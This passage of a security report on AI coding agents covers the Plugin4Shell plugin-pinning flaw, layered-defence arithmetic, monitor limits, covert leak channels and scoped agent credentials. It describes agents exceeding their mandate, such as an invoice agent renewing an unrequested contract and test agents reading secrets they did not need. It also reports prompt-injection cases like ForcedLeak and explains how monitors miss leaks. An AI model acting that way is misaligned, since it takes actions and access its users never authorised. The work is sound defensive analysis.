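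With plugin review, a marketplace makes that judgement instead, by inspecting the code before listing it. The review matters because Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox and inherit all of the user's permissions (Red Hat, 2026). A plugin's instructions can call a script, which can reach an MCP server, and the user approves the whole chain once, by installing the plugin.

The malicious skills that reviewers look for are rare. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular jobs. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 of them, in which analysts confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. Carelessness is much more common. In a separate study by the security company Snyk, about 13% of skills had at least one critical problem, a category that included exposed secrets as well as malware.

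A review also goes out of date when the author changes the code. Red Hat warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever version is current. The remedy is version pinning, in which the marketplace records a hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents did not enforce plugin pins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if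 they differ.

The attacker would first need control of a repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR had earlier found 925 skills that attackers could reach through such takeovers or already had, and it counts 134,000 affected agents. It calls the full chain proven, although it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning failure in separate research. AIR also sells a vetted marketplace, which it says was not affected.

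Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the victim did not have to do anything because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. An update could replace a plugin that was harmless when the user installed it. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents in May and told the vendors in June.

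Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and chose not to fix the flaw there. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its own hosting platform already prevents the substitution. AIR's researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

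A careful company might have relied on a trusted marketplace, a code review and a pin, but all three depended on the agent installing the requested code. A marketplace could reduce the risk by restricting where plugins were hosted, but only a change to the agent could restore the guarantee that it installed the requested code.

### What another layer adds

The cost of such a shared dependency can be worked out with illustrative numbers. Suppose that a company has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is the product of the miss rates:

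0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers and defeat every one of them. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a smaller share, r, of the remaining attacks. With m for the overall miss rate and c for the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness:

r = (m − c) / (1 − c) = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

If the layers' other misses are independent, the share that gets past n layers is:

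P = c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

For three layers this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050, or about 5.0%. This is fifty times the figure for independent layers, even though each layer tested alone would score the same in both cases.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Attacks that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 |
| Three independent layers | 10 |
| Three layers, 5% of attacks exploit a shared weakness | 501 |
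| Four layers with that same weakness | 500 |
| Three layers with that weakness, plus an independent control that misses 10% | 50 |
| Three layers, shared weakness reduced from 5% to 1% of attacks | 107 |

A fourth layer with the same weakness stops about one more attack in 10,000. An independent control with the same miss rate cuts the total miss rate from about 5.0% to 0.5%. The company could also reduce the shared weakness, which would help a lot even if no layer's individual score improved.

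Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general result for two intrusion detectors, A and B:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates, and θ_A(x) is the chance that A misses a particular attack x. The covariance is positive when attacks that tend to get past A also tend to get past B. For two of the layers in the example, the product is 1.0% and the covariance is about 4.3%, so the covariance accounts for most of the 5.3% that gets through. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was also far larger than the product in some experiments with separately written software.

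Those experiments contradicted the common hope that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In Plugin4Shell, a recent example, four vendors all left out the final check. A company that used two of these vendors' agents to guard against flaws in either would have had the same gap in both.

The 5% in the example would not stay fixed either, because attackers choose their attacks. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. If every attack used the shared weakness, the three layers would stop none of them, while the independent control would still stop nine in ten.

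Littlewood and Strigini think the usefulness of redundancy depends on the threat. In their view, some security specialists go too far in concluding that it is useless against a deliberate attacker because such an attacker can defeat two copies of a defence as easily as one. In the software experiments, systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. The table shows a similar benefit, since three layers with a shared weakness let through half as many attacks as one layer.

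Their advice is to make each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, so the two products with the highest scores may be the wrong pair to buy. A text classifier and a check that compares a plugin with its pin detect different things, so they are likely to make a better pair than two classifiers. To choose well, a company needs miss rates for each type of attack rather than an overall average.

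Published tests seldom measure layers together. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence alone for their main results, but they add that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails.

Anthropic's browser tests can be used to estimate how much protection a second layer adds. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its newer ones. On these figures, the older safeguards missed about 95% of the attacks that got past the model, and the newer ones missed about 18%. These estimates are rough because an adaptive attacker sends different attacks to each setup, but they suggest that the older safeguards added almost no protection beyond the model's own.

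### Weaknesses that agent defences share

On a company laptop, the most likely common cause of failure is the user's account, because the harness and the controls inside it usually run under that account. A malicious plugin also runs under the account, so the plugin's author may start at level 3, able to alter or avoid all of those controls at once.

A second possible shared weakness is the model family. If one company's model runs the agent, screens its input and reviews its actions, a text that misleads it in one role may mislead it in the others. Mixing model families should help, but perhaps less than buyers hope. Nasr and colleagues' search found text that got past both the agents and the classifiers protecting them, even though most of those classifiers were much smaller models of a different type.

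A single configuration file can hold an agent's permission rules and also start programs. When a company estimates what an attacker could still do, it should count two controls that depend on the same file as one.

### The case for blocking attacks early

One real campaign illustrates the value of stopping an attack before the agent does anything harmful. Pillar Security, a security vendor, describes a series of automated attacks on public code repositories in which the attacker replaced the configuration of an AI reviewer, Claude Code, with hostile instructions. Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. This is a single case, but the injection failed because the model had learned to resist it.

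Early controls also take little effort per attack. A developer trains a model to ignore injections once, and every customer benefits each time the training works. Comparing a plugin with its pin takes almost no time. Classifiers can block a lot of legitimate work, as the AgentDojo scores show, though Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The early layers also reduce the number of attacks that reach the later controls. In the illustrative example, three layers with a shared weakness still stop about 9,500 of every 10,000 attacks. If the independent control is an analyst who reviews suspicious transfers, they have about 500 cases to examine instead of 10,000. An analyst who missed one in ten would let about 50 attacks through, compared with 1,000 without the early layers.

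## Which harms can be stopped or seen at the point of effect?

Enforcing a payment limit or reviewing suspicious transfers doesn't require knowing how the attacker got in. Before a company can place controls like these, it has to decide which effects it most needs to prevent.

### Starting from the loss

Young and Leveson argue in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that security and safety professionals share the same basic task of preventing losses. Their security method, STPA-Sec, extends a technique for analysing hazards in complex systems such as aircraft.

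The analysis begins with a list of losses the organisation cannot accept. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and look for control actions that could lead to a loss. Taking an action can be harmful, and so can omitting it, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or too late. For example, a coding agent can do harm by merging an unreviewed change or by skipping the security test. The analysts consider attackers only in the last step, when they ask how each harmful action could come about, by accident or on purpose. Starting with losses is practical because a company's list of unacceptable losses is short and changes slowly, while attackers keep finding new routes.

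Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a similar method for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It assumes that a skilled attacker who targets a network "can and will" get in. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) tell the team to assume that the attacker already has every credential, understands the equipment and has ample resources. This attacker is stronger than the one at level 4, who controls one machine.

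CCE has four phases. They can be applied to the developer who asks a coding agent to fix a parser while an old cloud credential sits on the laptop:

1. **Choose the event.** The team lists events that would seriously damage the company and scores each for severity, using criteria such as duration, cost and confidence in the restored system. Suppose it chooses the permanent loss of the production database.
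2. **Map what the event depends on.** The team looks for "unverified trust", meaning things the company relies on without checking. Here, the cloud service accepts the old credential from any machine, and the backups are in the same account as the database.
3. **Plan the attack as an attacker would.** The team works out what the attacker would need to know and control. In this case, one credential with deletion rights over both the database and its backups would be enough.
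4. **Remove the effect, or make it harder to achieve and easier to recover from.** The team might keep a backup that no account can delete before a set date. It might also add an alert for bulk deletions and rehearse restoring the data.

In the last phase, CCE distinguishes protections, which make the event impossible to cause by digital means, from mitigations, which help the company detect an attack, respond or recover. The guide's example of a protection is a float switch on a storage tank with a computer-controlled pump. If the tank gets too full, the switch, which is separate from the computer, physically cuts power to the pump, so an attacker who controls the computer still cannot make the tank overflow. The locked backup is a similar outcome-based control for the database. An attacker could delete the live copy and interrupt the business, but could not destroy the data permanently.

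The assumption that the attacker has every credential is too strict for everyday use. It would make approval by a second person worthless, because the attacker could approve the request too. The assumption is more useful for the one or two events a company could not survive, and Freeman and colleagues intend CCE as a form of triage.

Both methods are less helpful with stolen data. CCE deals with physical sabotage, which the guide contrasts with attacks on sensitive information. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises Young and Leveson's method for not considering data confidentiality and proposes an extension based on data flows. Data theft is also harder to notice than physical damage such as an overflowing tank, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

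### Preventing, capping and detecting an effect

An outcome-based control can prevent an effect, limit its size or detect it afterwards. The rule that stops the coding agent from merging its own fix is preventive.

Preventive controls don't have to make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that check a proposed action against the state of a database before the action runs. In its benchmark tests, these checks could raise the share of tasks the agent completed, because they blocked mistaken changes that would have made a task impossible to finish.

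Other effects are sometimes legitimate, so a company cannot forbid them outright. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes allowing low-risk information flows, blocking unacceptable ones and referring uncertain ones to a person. For example, the user would have to approve putting private information in an email.

A cap limits how much harm can get through, though some still may. An O'Reilly article gives the example of a purchasing agent that can pay only vendors on an approved register. Ordinary software outside the model rejects any invoice above $50,000 and requires a person's approval for any above $10,000. If injected text causes the agent to propose a payment of $1.2 million, the software discards the request before it reaches the payment system.

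A limit on each payment does not limit the total. In this example, a hundred invoices of $9,900 to an approved vendor would come to $990,000, and no invoice would need a person's approval. The company therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit on either the total or the number of payments.

Detection leaves the effect in place until someone responds. If a hijacked agent alters 1,000 customer records a minute and an analyst stops it after 20 minutes, the company can restore the 20,000 records from a backup. If the agent had sent those records to an outsider instead, the analyst could stop further copying but could not recall what was already sent, however accurate the alert. Detection alone is therefore a reasonable choice for reversible effects, provided the company can repair the damage, but a poor one for disclosure. Leaked credentials are a partial exception, since the company can revoke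 them before the thief uses them.

Detection is more valuable before the harmful effect occurs. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that found an intruder in its office network months before the December 2015 power cuts and took action. The company did not fully remove the intruder's access, but it may have escaped the attack because it caused the intruder trouble. None of the companies that lost power had detected the intruders beforehand. This is weak evidence, because the attackers may have had other reasons for choosing their targets.

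The response also has to cover everything the agent has started. OpenAI warns that a token the agent passed to another service may remain valid after the agent is stopped, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Responders therefore need to stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

The table below compares five effects and shows when each could first become visible. It omits typical detection times because they depend on the company's systems and OpenAI's guide gives none.

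| Effect | Where it is visible | How late | Can a control block it? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Network proxy, data store's access log | During the transfer if the destination or volume is unusual; perhaps never on a permitted channel | Yes for unapproved destinations; on permitted ones it can often only cap the amount | No, though it can revoke leaked credentials |
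| Code change | Repository, review and build records | When the agent proposes it, or much later if the reviewer misses it | Yes, before merging | Yes in the repository, but not what the code did after it ran |
| Payment | Payment system | At the request | Yes if it breaks a limit or names an unapproved payee | Sometimes, with the cooperation of the bank or recipient |
| Persistence | Start-up programs and agent settings on the host, provider account records | When the attacker makes the change, or at the next inspection | Partly, through protected files and restrictions on new programs | Usually, by rebuilding the machine and revoking credentials |
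| Spread to other machines | Network traffic between machines, sign-in records on the target | At the first connection or sign-in | Yes, by separating networks and restricting sign-ins | Slowly, because each affected machine needs cleaning |

### What a monitor can enforce

Disclosure is the hardest of these effects to control, partly because of a limit on what any monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way.

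Such a monitor sees only the run in front of it. It cannot see what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data. A policy is therefore enforceable only if the monitor can judge each run separately. Schneider writes this condition as:

P(Π): for every run σ in Π, p(σ) is true

Here Π is the set of runs the program can produce, P is the policy, and p is a test on a single run. A forbidden run must also break the policy at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. A policy with these features is a safety property, which requires that a particular bad thing never happens.

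Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, in which it allows no sending. The monitor can stop the violation because it happens at a definite point, the attempted send.

A monitor cannot enforce every reasonable policy. It could stop a support agent from closing a case before replying to the customer, but it could not make the agent reply. It also cannot enforce some policies that have a definite point of violation. For example, if nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a service, the monitor can detect that the deadline has passed but cannot keep it from passing.

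Even an enforceable rule may be hard to apply. Schneider notes that the ban on sending works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, however obscure. For an agent with a remote model, that includes the harness's messages to the model provider. Applied literally, the rule would stop the coding agent as soon as it had read the parser's source, because the harness could not send the text to the model. The company would have to exempt the provider, but in Darktrace's test the stolen file left through the provider's own address.

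Later researchers extended Schneider's analysis to monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a program, which lets them enforce more policies (*What Can Be Enforced?*, 2026). Other work separates actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors best combine practicality with demonstrated safety improvements, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps.

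### Leaks that one run cannot reveal

A company might want to guarantee that no secret influenced an agent's output, but a monitor watching one run cannot enforce exactly this policy. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a program that can print 0, print 1 or print a secret bit, which is itself either 0 or 1. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is. If a programmer replaces this program with one that always prints the secret, every run leaks it. But the original program could also have produced each of those outputs, so someone who sees only a 1 cannot tell which program printed it.

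To find the leak, an observer has to consider what the program would print if the secret were different. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a policy that applies to a set of runs as a whole. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The user might have the same free slots in two different weeks, with a busy slot that is an ordinary meeting in one week and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers different times because of the interview, it has disclosed something about the reason, even though each message contains only times when the user is free.

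They state the policy as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this formula, "low" is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, "hi" is the sensitive context, and D picks out the part of that context the agent may use, such as which slots are free. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α picks out the parts that matter to the policy. If two runs differ only in information the agent may not use, their disclosures must match.

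From this, Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any violation of the policy if it judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm. Every run matches itself, so every run complies when taken alone, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run cannot flag any run. Replacing the monitor with a more capable model does not help, because the information it needs is in the other run.

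In their experiments, nine language models reviewed the individual actions in a pair of runs like this and approved almost all of them. When the same models saw both runs together, they flagged the violation.

A company can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every outgoing message after the agent has read confidential material, or it can run the agent again with the confidential details changed and compare the outputs. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, the comparison needs many samples and gives statistical evidence rather than proof. None of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way. The MELON defence also runs an agent twice, but to detect injected instructions rather than leaks.

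The proof is also limited to secrets that influence a choice without appearing in the message. Such a channel would be a slow way to steal a whole customer database. If an agent instead copies a customer file to an unapproved address, the transfer is a definite event that an ordinary monitor can block. A monitor can also label sensitive data and track it as the agent moves it, although this produces some false alarms.

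Monitors can also catch some harmful combinations of permitted actions within one run. In another of the experiments, an agent built on an open-weight model went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permissible on its own. A guard that tracked the combination of actions eliminated these failures, while one that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

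*PACE* (2026), which proposes a control on an agent's tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it. It counts an attack as successful if the agent discloses a secret or causes an irreversible effect that nobody requested. This criterion suits an outcome-based control because detection cannot undo those effects.

### Leaks through permitted channels

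An attacker may be able to leak data through a permitted route. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing it to its owner. The customer blocks messages and shared files, but the owner still has to receive a copy of the bill. If the program can influence the bill, it can encode some of the data there.

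Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, because it exists to carry information. He also describes covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could vary its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Complete isolation would close all these channels, but Lampson considers it impractical. A completely isolated agent could not contact a remote model or deliver its work.

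He therefore allows a confined program to call other programs, as long as they are also confined or the customer trusts them. An approved list of network destinations relies on the same kind of trust, which can go out of date. O'Reilly's article describes ForcedLeak, an attack that the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Injected text in a web form caused an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform to send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's approved list. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. To the company's controls, the transfer looked like ordinary traffic to a trusted site.

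Salesforce could have prevented this version of the leak by removing the expired domain from its list. The bill is a harder problem because it goes to the correct destination. A coding agent's draft pull request is the same kind of channel, and the agent must be able to write one so that its colleagues can review it. If the agent put secrets in the draft, anyone with access to the repository could read them.

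Lampson's answer for the bill is to restrict its form, which can reduce a leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The same approach would work for the scheduling assistant. Suppose it must offer exactly three of ten free slots, in calendar order and with no added text. There are 120 possible messages, so each can carry at most:

log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits

At that rate, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take at least 19 messages, while a single short free-text reply could contain the whole key. The restriction also makes the assistant less helpful, since it can no longer explain a suggestion or answer a question.

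Lampson also points out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its incorrect results. This is another reason not to rely on detecting disclosure afterwards. A company can instead keep the agent from reading secrets it does not need, so that no output channel can reveal them.

### Where the control has to sit

A control that works in theory can still fail if the attacker can change it. Schneider's monitors must be isolated, meaning the program they watch cannot alter their rules or their record of what has happened. They also need complete and accurate information about the program's actions. The table applies these conditions to the four levels of compromise.

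| Position of the control | Level 1: injected text | Level 2: altered harness | Level 3: code under the user's account | Level 4: administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Survives if the agent cannot change the harness's settings | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| In the operating system | Survives | Survives if it also covers plugins and other programs the harness starts | Survives only where the user's account cannot change it | Fails |
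| On the network, outside the host | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if traffic cannot avoid it |
| At the affected resource | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the attacker also gains control of the resource |

"Survives" means only that the control still enforces its rule. A surviving network proxy will still pass data to an approved destination, and a payment system will still pay an invoice below its limit.

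Laptops complicate the network row. In the office, all traffic may have to pass through the company's proxy. At home, software on the laptop often directs traffic to the proxy, and an attacker with administrator rights could turn that software off and send traffic around the proxy. The company can reduce this problem by making its important systems accept connections only through the proxy, but files already on the laptop could still leave by another route.

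Approval at the resource has a similar weakness. If a developer requests and approves a production change on the same laptop, an attacker who controls the laptop may be able to do both. Approval by a second person on a different machine is a more independent check.

OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The table supports this advice, since controls at the affected resource do not depend on the laptop. Schneider gives the related reason that if everything a policy concerns happens in one component, that component can enforce the policy without requiring trust in the rest of the system.

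Controls at a single resource are limited because each resource records only part of what the agent does. A customer database records that the agent read a file, and a mail server records that it sent a message. Both actions may be allowed, but together they may disclose the file. For this reason, OpenAI recommends reviewing tools in combination, with particular attention to agents that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company.

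Checks at the resource also work best on requests with a fixed structure. O'Reilly's article recommends using ordinary software for these checks instead of a second language model. Software can check an invoice against a limit but cannot reliably decide whether an email is fraudulent. For decisions like that, the article recommends keeping the consequences reversible and having a person review the more serious cases.

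A request can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew the company's expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The payment system may accept the vendor and the amount, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. An attacker could exploit the same gap by steering the agent towards a payment that the rules allow.

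A lower payment limit would not distinguish a payment for an unauthorised contract from a legitimate invoice, because both could be for the same amount. The payment system would need data on which task the agent was performing and whether that task included new contracts. The agent's own explanation is unreliable because an attacker may have influenced it, so the data has to come from a source the agent cannot alter, such as a task-scoped credential issued before the work began.

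## What can identity controls limit?

If the agent held a task-scoped credential, the payment system could reject the contract renewal. An agent that works through an employee's session has no such limit, because the systems it contacts cannot distinguish it from the employee.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, so the output replaced the billing records.

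Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else induces to use its own authority on their behalf. Nobody had broken into the compiler, but it had no way to mark a write as done for a particular user, so its full permissions applied to every request.

An agent using a developer's session is in a similar position. It has the developer's authority, but some of its instructions may come from a repository file written by a stranger. When the agent follows those instructions, the code-hosting service receives requests from a valid session and applies the developer's permissions.

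An employee can also borrow the agent's authority. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that runs under its own broad credentials. An employee who cannot open a confidential repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents, and so can anyone who takes over that employee's account. Goel's remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which gives the assistant no more access than the person asking has.

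That remedy isn't enough for the parser bug, because the developer's own access already extends far beyond the task. The agent's access should be what remains after applying three limits:

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is what the developer may do, A is what the company lets this agent do for anyone, and T is what the task needs. Suppose the developer can merge changes and delete cloud data, but the company lets the agent only read code and propose changes, and the task concerns one repository. The agent can then read that repository and propose a change to it.

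### How a separate agent identity works

To apply these limits, a service needs to know which agent is acting and for whom. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose building this from existing standards. The main one is OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind screens that ask whether an app may access a user's account. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement with a separate token for the task. Together, they suggest the following steps for the parser bug:

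1. **Identify the agent runtime.** The company's identity system checks the running program and its surroundings, then issues it a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key.
2. **Identify the person.** The developer signs in to an authorization server, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the access. The agent never receives the developer's password.
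3. **Identify the task.** The company creates a task token tied to the developer and the agent runtime, with the task's purpose and limits.
4. **Exchange the token.** The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the task token for a narrower credential that works only at the code-hosting service.
5. **Check the request.** The service verifies the credential and decides whether it covers the requested action.

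The credential from step 4 might contain the following information. The 15-minute lifetime is an illustration.

| Field | Value for the parser bug | Request the service would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer | One that exceeds the developer's own rights |
| Agent | This coding agent's identifier | One from an agent the company has suspended |
| Audience | The code-hosting service | None here, but other services would refuse the credential |
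| Scope | Read the parser repository and open a draft change | Merging the change or reading another repository |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Anything later |

This scope holds against injected text. It also survives an altered harness, provided the authorization server refuses to issue the agent anything broader.

The permitted action can still trigger a more powerful one. Goel warns that automated build pipelines often run with production credentials that the agent lacks. If opening a draft starts such a pipeline on the agent's code, the agent may gain access to production even though its token cannot merge. The company therefore has to consider what opening a draft triggers, as well as what the token directly permits.

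A service that calls other services needs a similar precaution. Kasselman and colleagues say a tool should not forward the token it received from the agent, because anyone who obtained it from a later service could reuse it. The tool should exchange it for a token meant for the next service. Within a service, they recommend transaction tokens, which cover one operation and fix its details. For a payment, the token can include the amount, so an attacker who copies it from a log cannot use it for a larger payment.

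### Who decides what the task needs?

Someone still has to translate a task such as "fix the parser bug" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of scope. The method matters because an agent that chooses its own permissions after reading the repository could request whatever access is suggested by text injected there.

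A company could avoid this by fixing the permissions for each kind of task in advance, so that an agent fixing any bug may read one repository and open a draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described a related idea, a pre-approved "flight plan" that limits what an agent may do. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, presents the flight plan as a way to avoid asking users for approval so often that they stop reading the requests.

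Some tasks will need more access partway through. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click on an approval prompt in the agent's own interface should not count as authorization. The authorization server should obtain the approval itself, for example through a notification on the developer's phone, and then issue a new grant. A hostile plugin would then gain nothing by faking the prompt. The developer could still approve a harmful request by mistake, and Kasselman and colleagues note that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly with mid-task approvals.

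### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Many services still accept API keys, fixed strings that work for anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them.

Suppose a thief copies a key to a database of one million customer records. The key is valid for 90 days, and the database lets each client download 1,000 records a minute. The thief can take everything in 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours, so if the company notices and revokes the key after three days, it will be far too late to prevent the loss.

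A thief who copied a 15-minute token as soon as it was issued could take at most 15,000 records, or 1.5% of the total. The token would expire whether or not anyone noticed the theft.

The 90-day key lasts 8,640 times as long as the token, but the difference in harm depends on how fast the attacker can work. A thief could probably copy the parser repository within a minute, so a 15-minute limit would hardly help. The token's scope does help there, because it excludes the company's other repositories. A short lifetime is more useful when the theft takes hours or when an attacker finds the token in an old log.

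The calculation also changes if the attacker stays on the developer's laptop, because the attacker can have the agent request a new token each time one expires. With 67 tokens in a row, the attacker could download the whole database in 17 hours, the same time as with the key. The attacker can then continue until the intrusion or the task ends, whichever comes first, and may be able to start new tasks if they control the developer's account.

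An attacker might not need to stay on the laptop if it stores a long-lived token for obtaining new access tokens, as the Keychain entry in the Silverfort dispute did. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens gives little protection against an attacker who steals that long-lived token.

Renewal does give the company another chance to refuse. Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking the agent's software and environment at each renewal, and issuing nothing if the checks fail. These checks could expose an altered harness but would do less against injected text, which leaves the software unchanged. An attacker with administrator rights could also falsify any evidence that depends only on software on the laptop.

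### Binding a token to a device

An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. A bound token also requires a private key that stays on the device. The token identifies the matching public key, and the agent uses the private key to sign each request or establish the connection. The service accepts the request only if the two keys match.

@IT reports that NIST recommends one such method, DPoP, to reduce the risk of someone else using a stolen token. The protection depends on where the private key is stored. If it is in a file, a thief can copy it along with the token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping the key in dedicated hardware where possible, such as the security chip in many laptops, though they don't require this.

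This kind of binding would have stopped Silverfort from reusing a stolen credential on a second computer, if the service had required proof of possession of the key. But malicious code on the original laptop can often use the chip to sign requests, just as the agent does, without extracting the key. The service would then receive a valid token and a valid signature from the expected device.

| Credential | A thief copies it to another machine | An attacker stays on the host | Injected text steers the agent |
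|---|---|---|---|
| Broad 90-day key | Works until expiry or revocation | Works until expiry or revocation | Can use everything the key permits |
| Narrow 15-minute token | Works for at most 15 minutes, within its scope | The attacker can request more | Can use only what the scope permits |
| Narrow 15-minute token bound to a hardware key | Fails | The attacker can request more and have them signed | Can use only what the scope permits |

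Binding makes no difference in the last column, because the legitimate agent makes the requests from the legitimate device. Only the scope limits what injected text can make the agent do. The table also assumes that the agent can't reach the developer's other credentials, which depends on least privilege on the host. According to @IT, NIST warns that a local agent with the user's full account can impersonate the user and is hard to track in a central identity register.

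All three credentials also depend on the system that issues or recognises them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short token lifetimes offer little protection against this, since the holder of a signing key can make a new token whenever the last one expires. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting tokens, which covers securing signing keys, limiting their use and verifying every token. A company that moves all its agents to one token issuer removes many scattered keys but may create a common cause of failure.

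### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations. To see why, suppose the coding agent receives a 15-minute token at 10:00 and starts a long build job on another server at 10:03. At 10:05 the security team suspects that the agent has been hijacked.

If the team only stops the agent, the build continues and anyone who has copied the token can use it until 10:15. Revoking only the token leaves the agent able to change files on the laptop, and the agent may get a replacement token at 10:06. The build may continue in this case too. The team therefore needs to block new tokens for this agent, revoke the existing ones, stop the agent and cancel the build. Blocking new tokens early matters most when an attacker is on the host and can restart the agent.

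Revocation may not take effect immediately either. A service that checks a token's signature and expiry itself, without contacting the issuer, could accept the revoked token until it expires at 10:15. A service that checks with the issuer on every request would refuse the next one, but it depends on the issuer being available and responding quickly. Kasselman and colleagues allow both methods. They also recommend security signals, which are messages that notify services when a session or token should no longer work. Without these signals, the delay at a service that checks tokens itself could last as long as the token's lifetime.

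If the coding agent has a separate identity, the team can suspend it and let the developer keep working. The team can't suspend an agent that uses the developer's session without locking out the developer too. Even with a separate identity, the team has to revoke the developer's sessions if the attacker has code running under the developer's account.

### What experiments have measured

Goel's experiment gives some independent evidence about excess access. The test agent had tools for reading and writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting pipelines. In 40% of runs without defences, it used the command tool for a task that needed only the file tools. In all ten runs of another scenario, it accessed secrets available in its environment. In all ten runs of a third, a pipeline script sent secrets out.

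With only ten runs per scenario, these rates are imprecise. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The rates also come from a purpose-built agent, as Goel's injection runs do, but they suggest that an agent will use access it doesn't need with little provocation.

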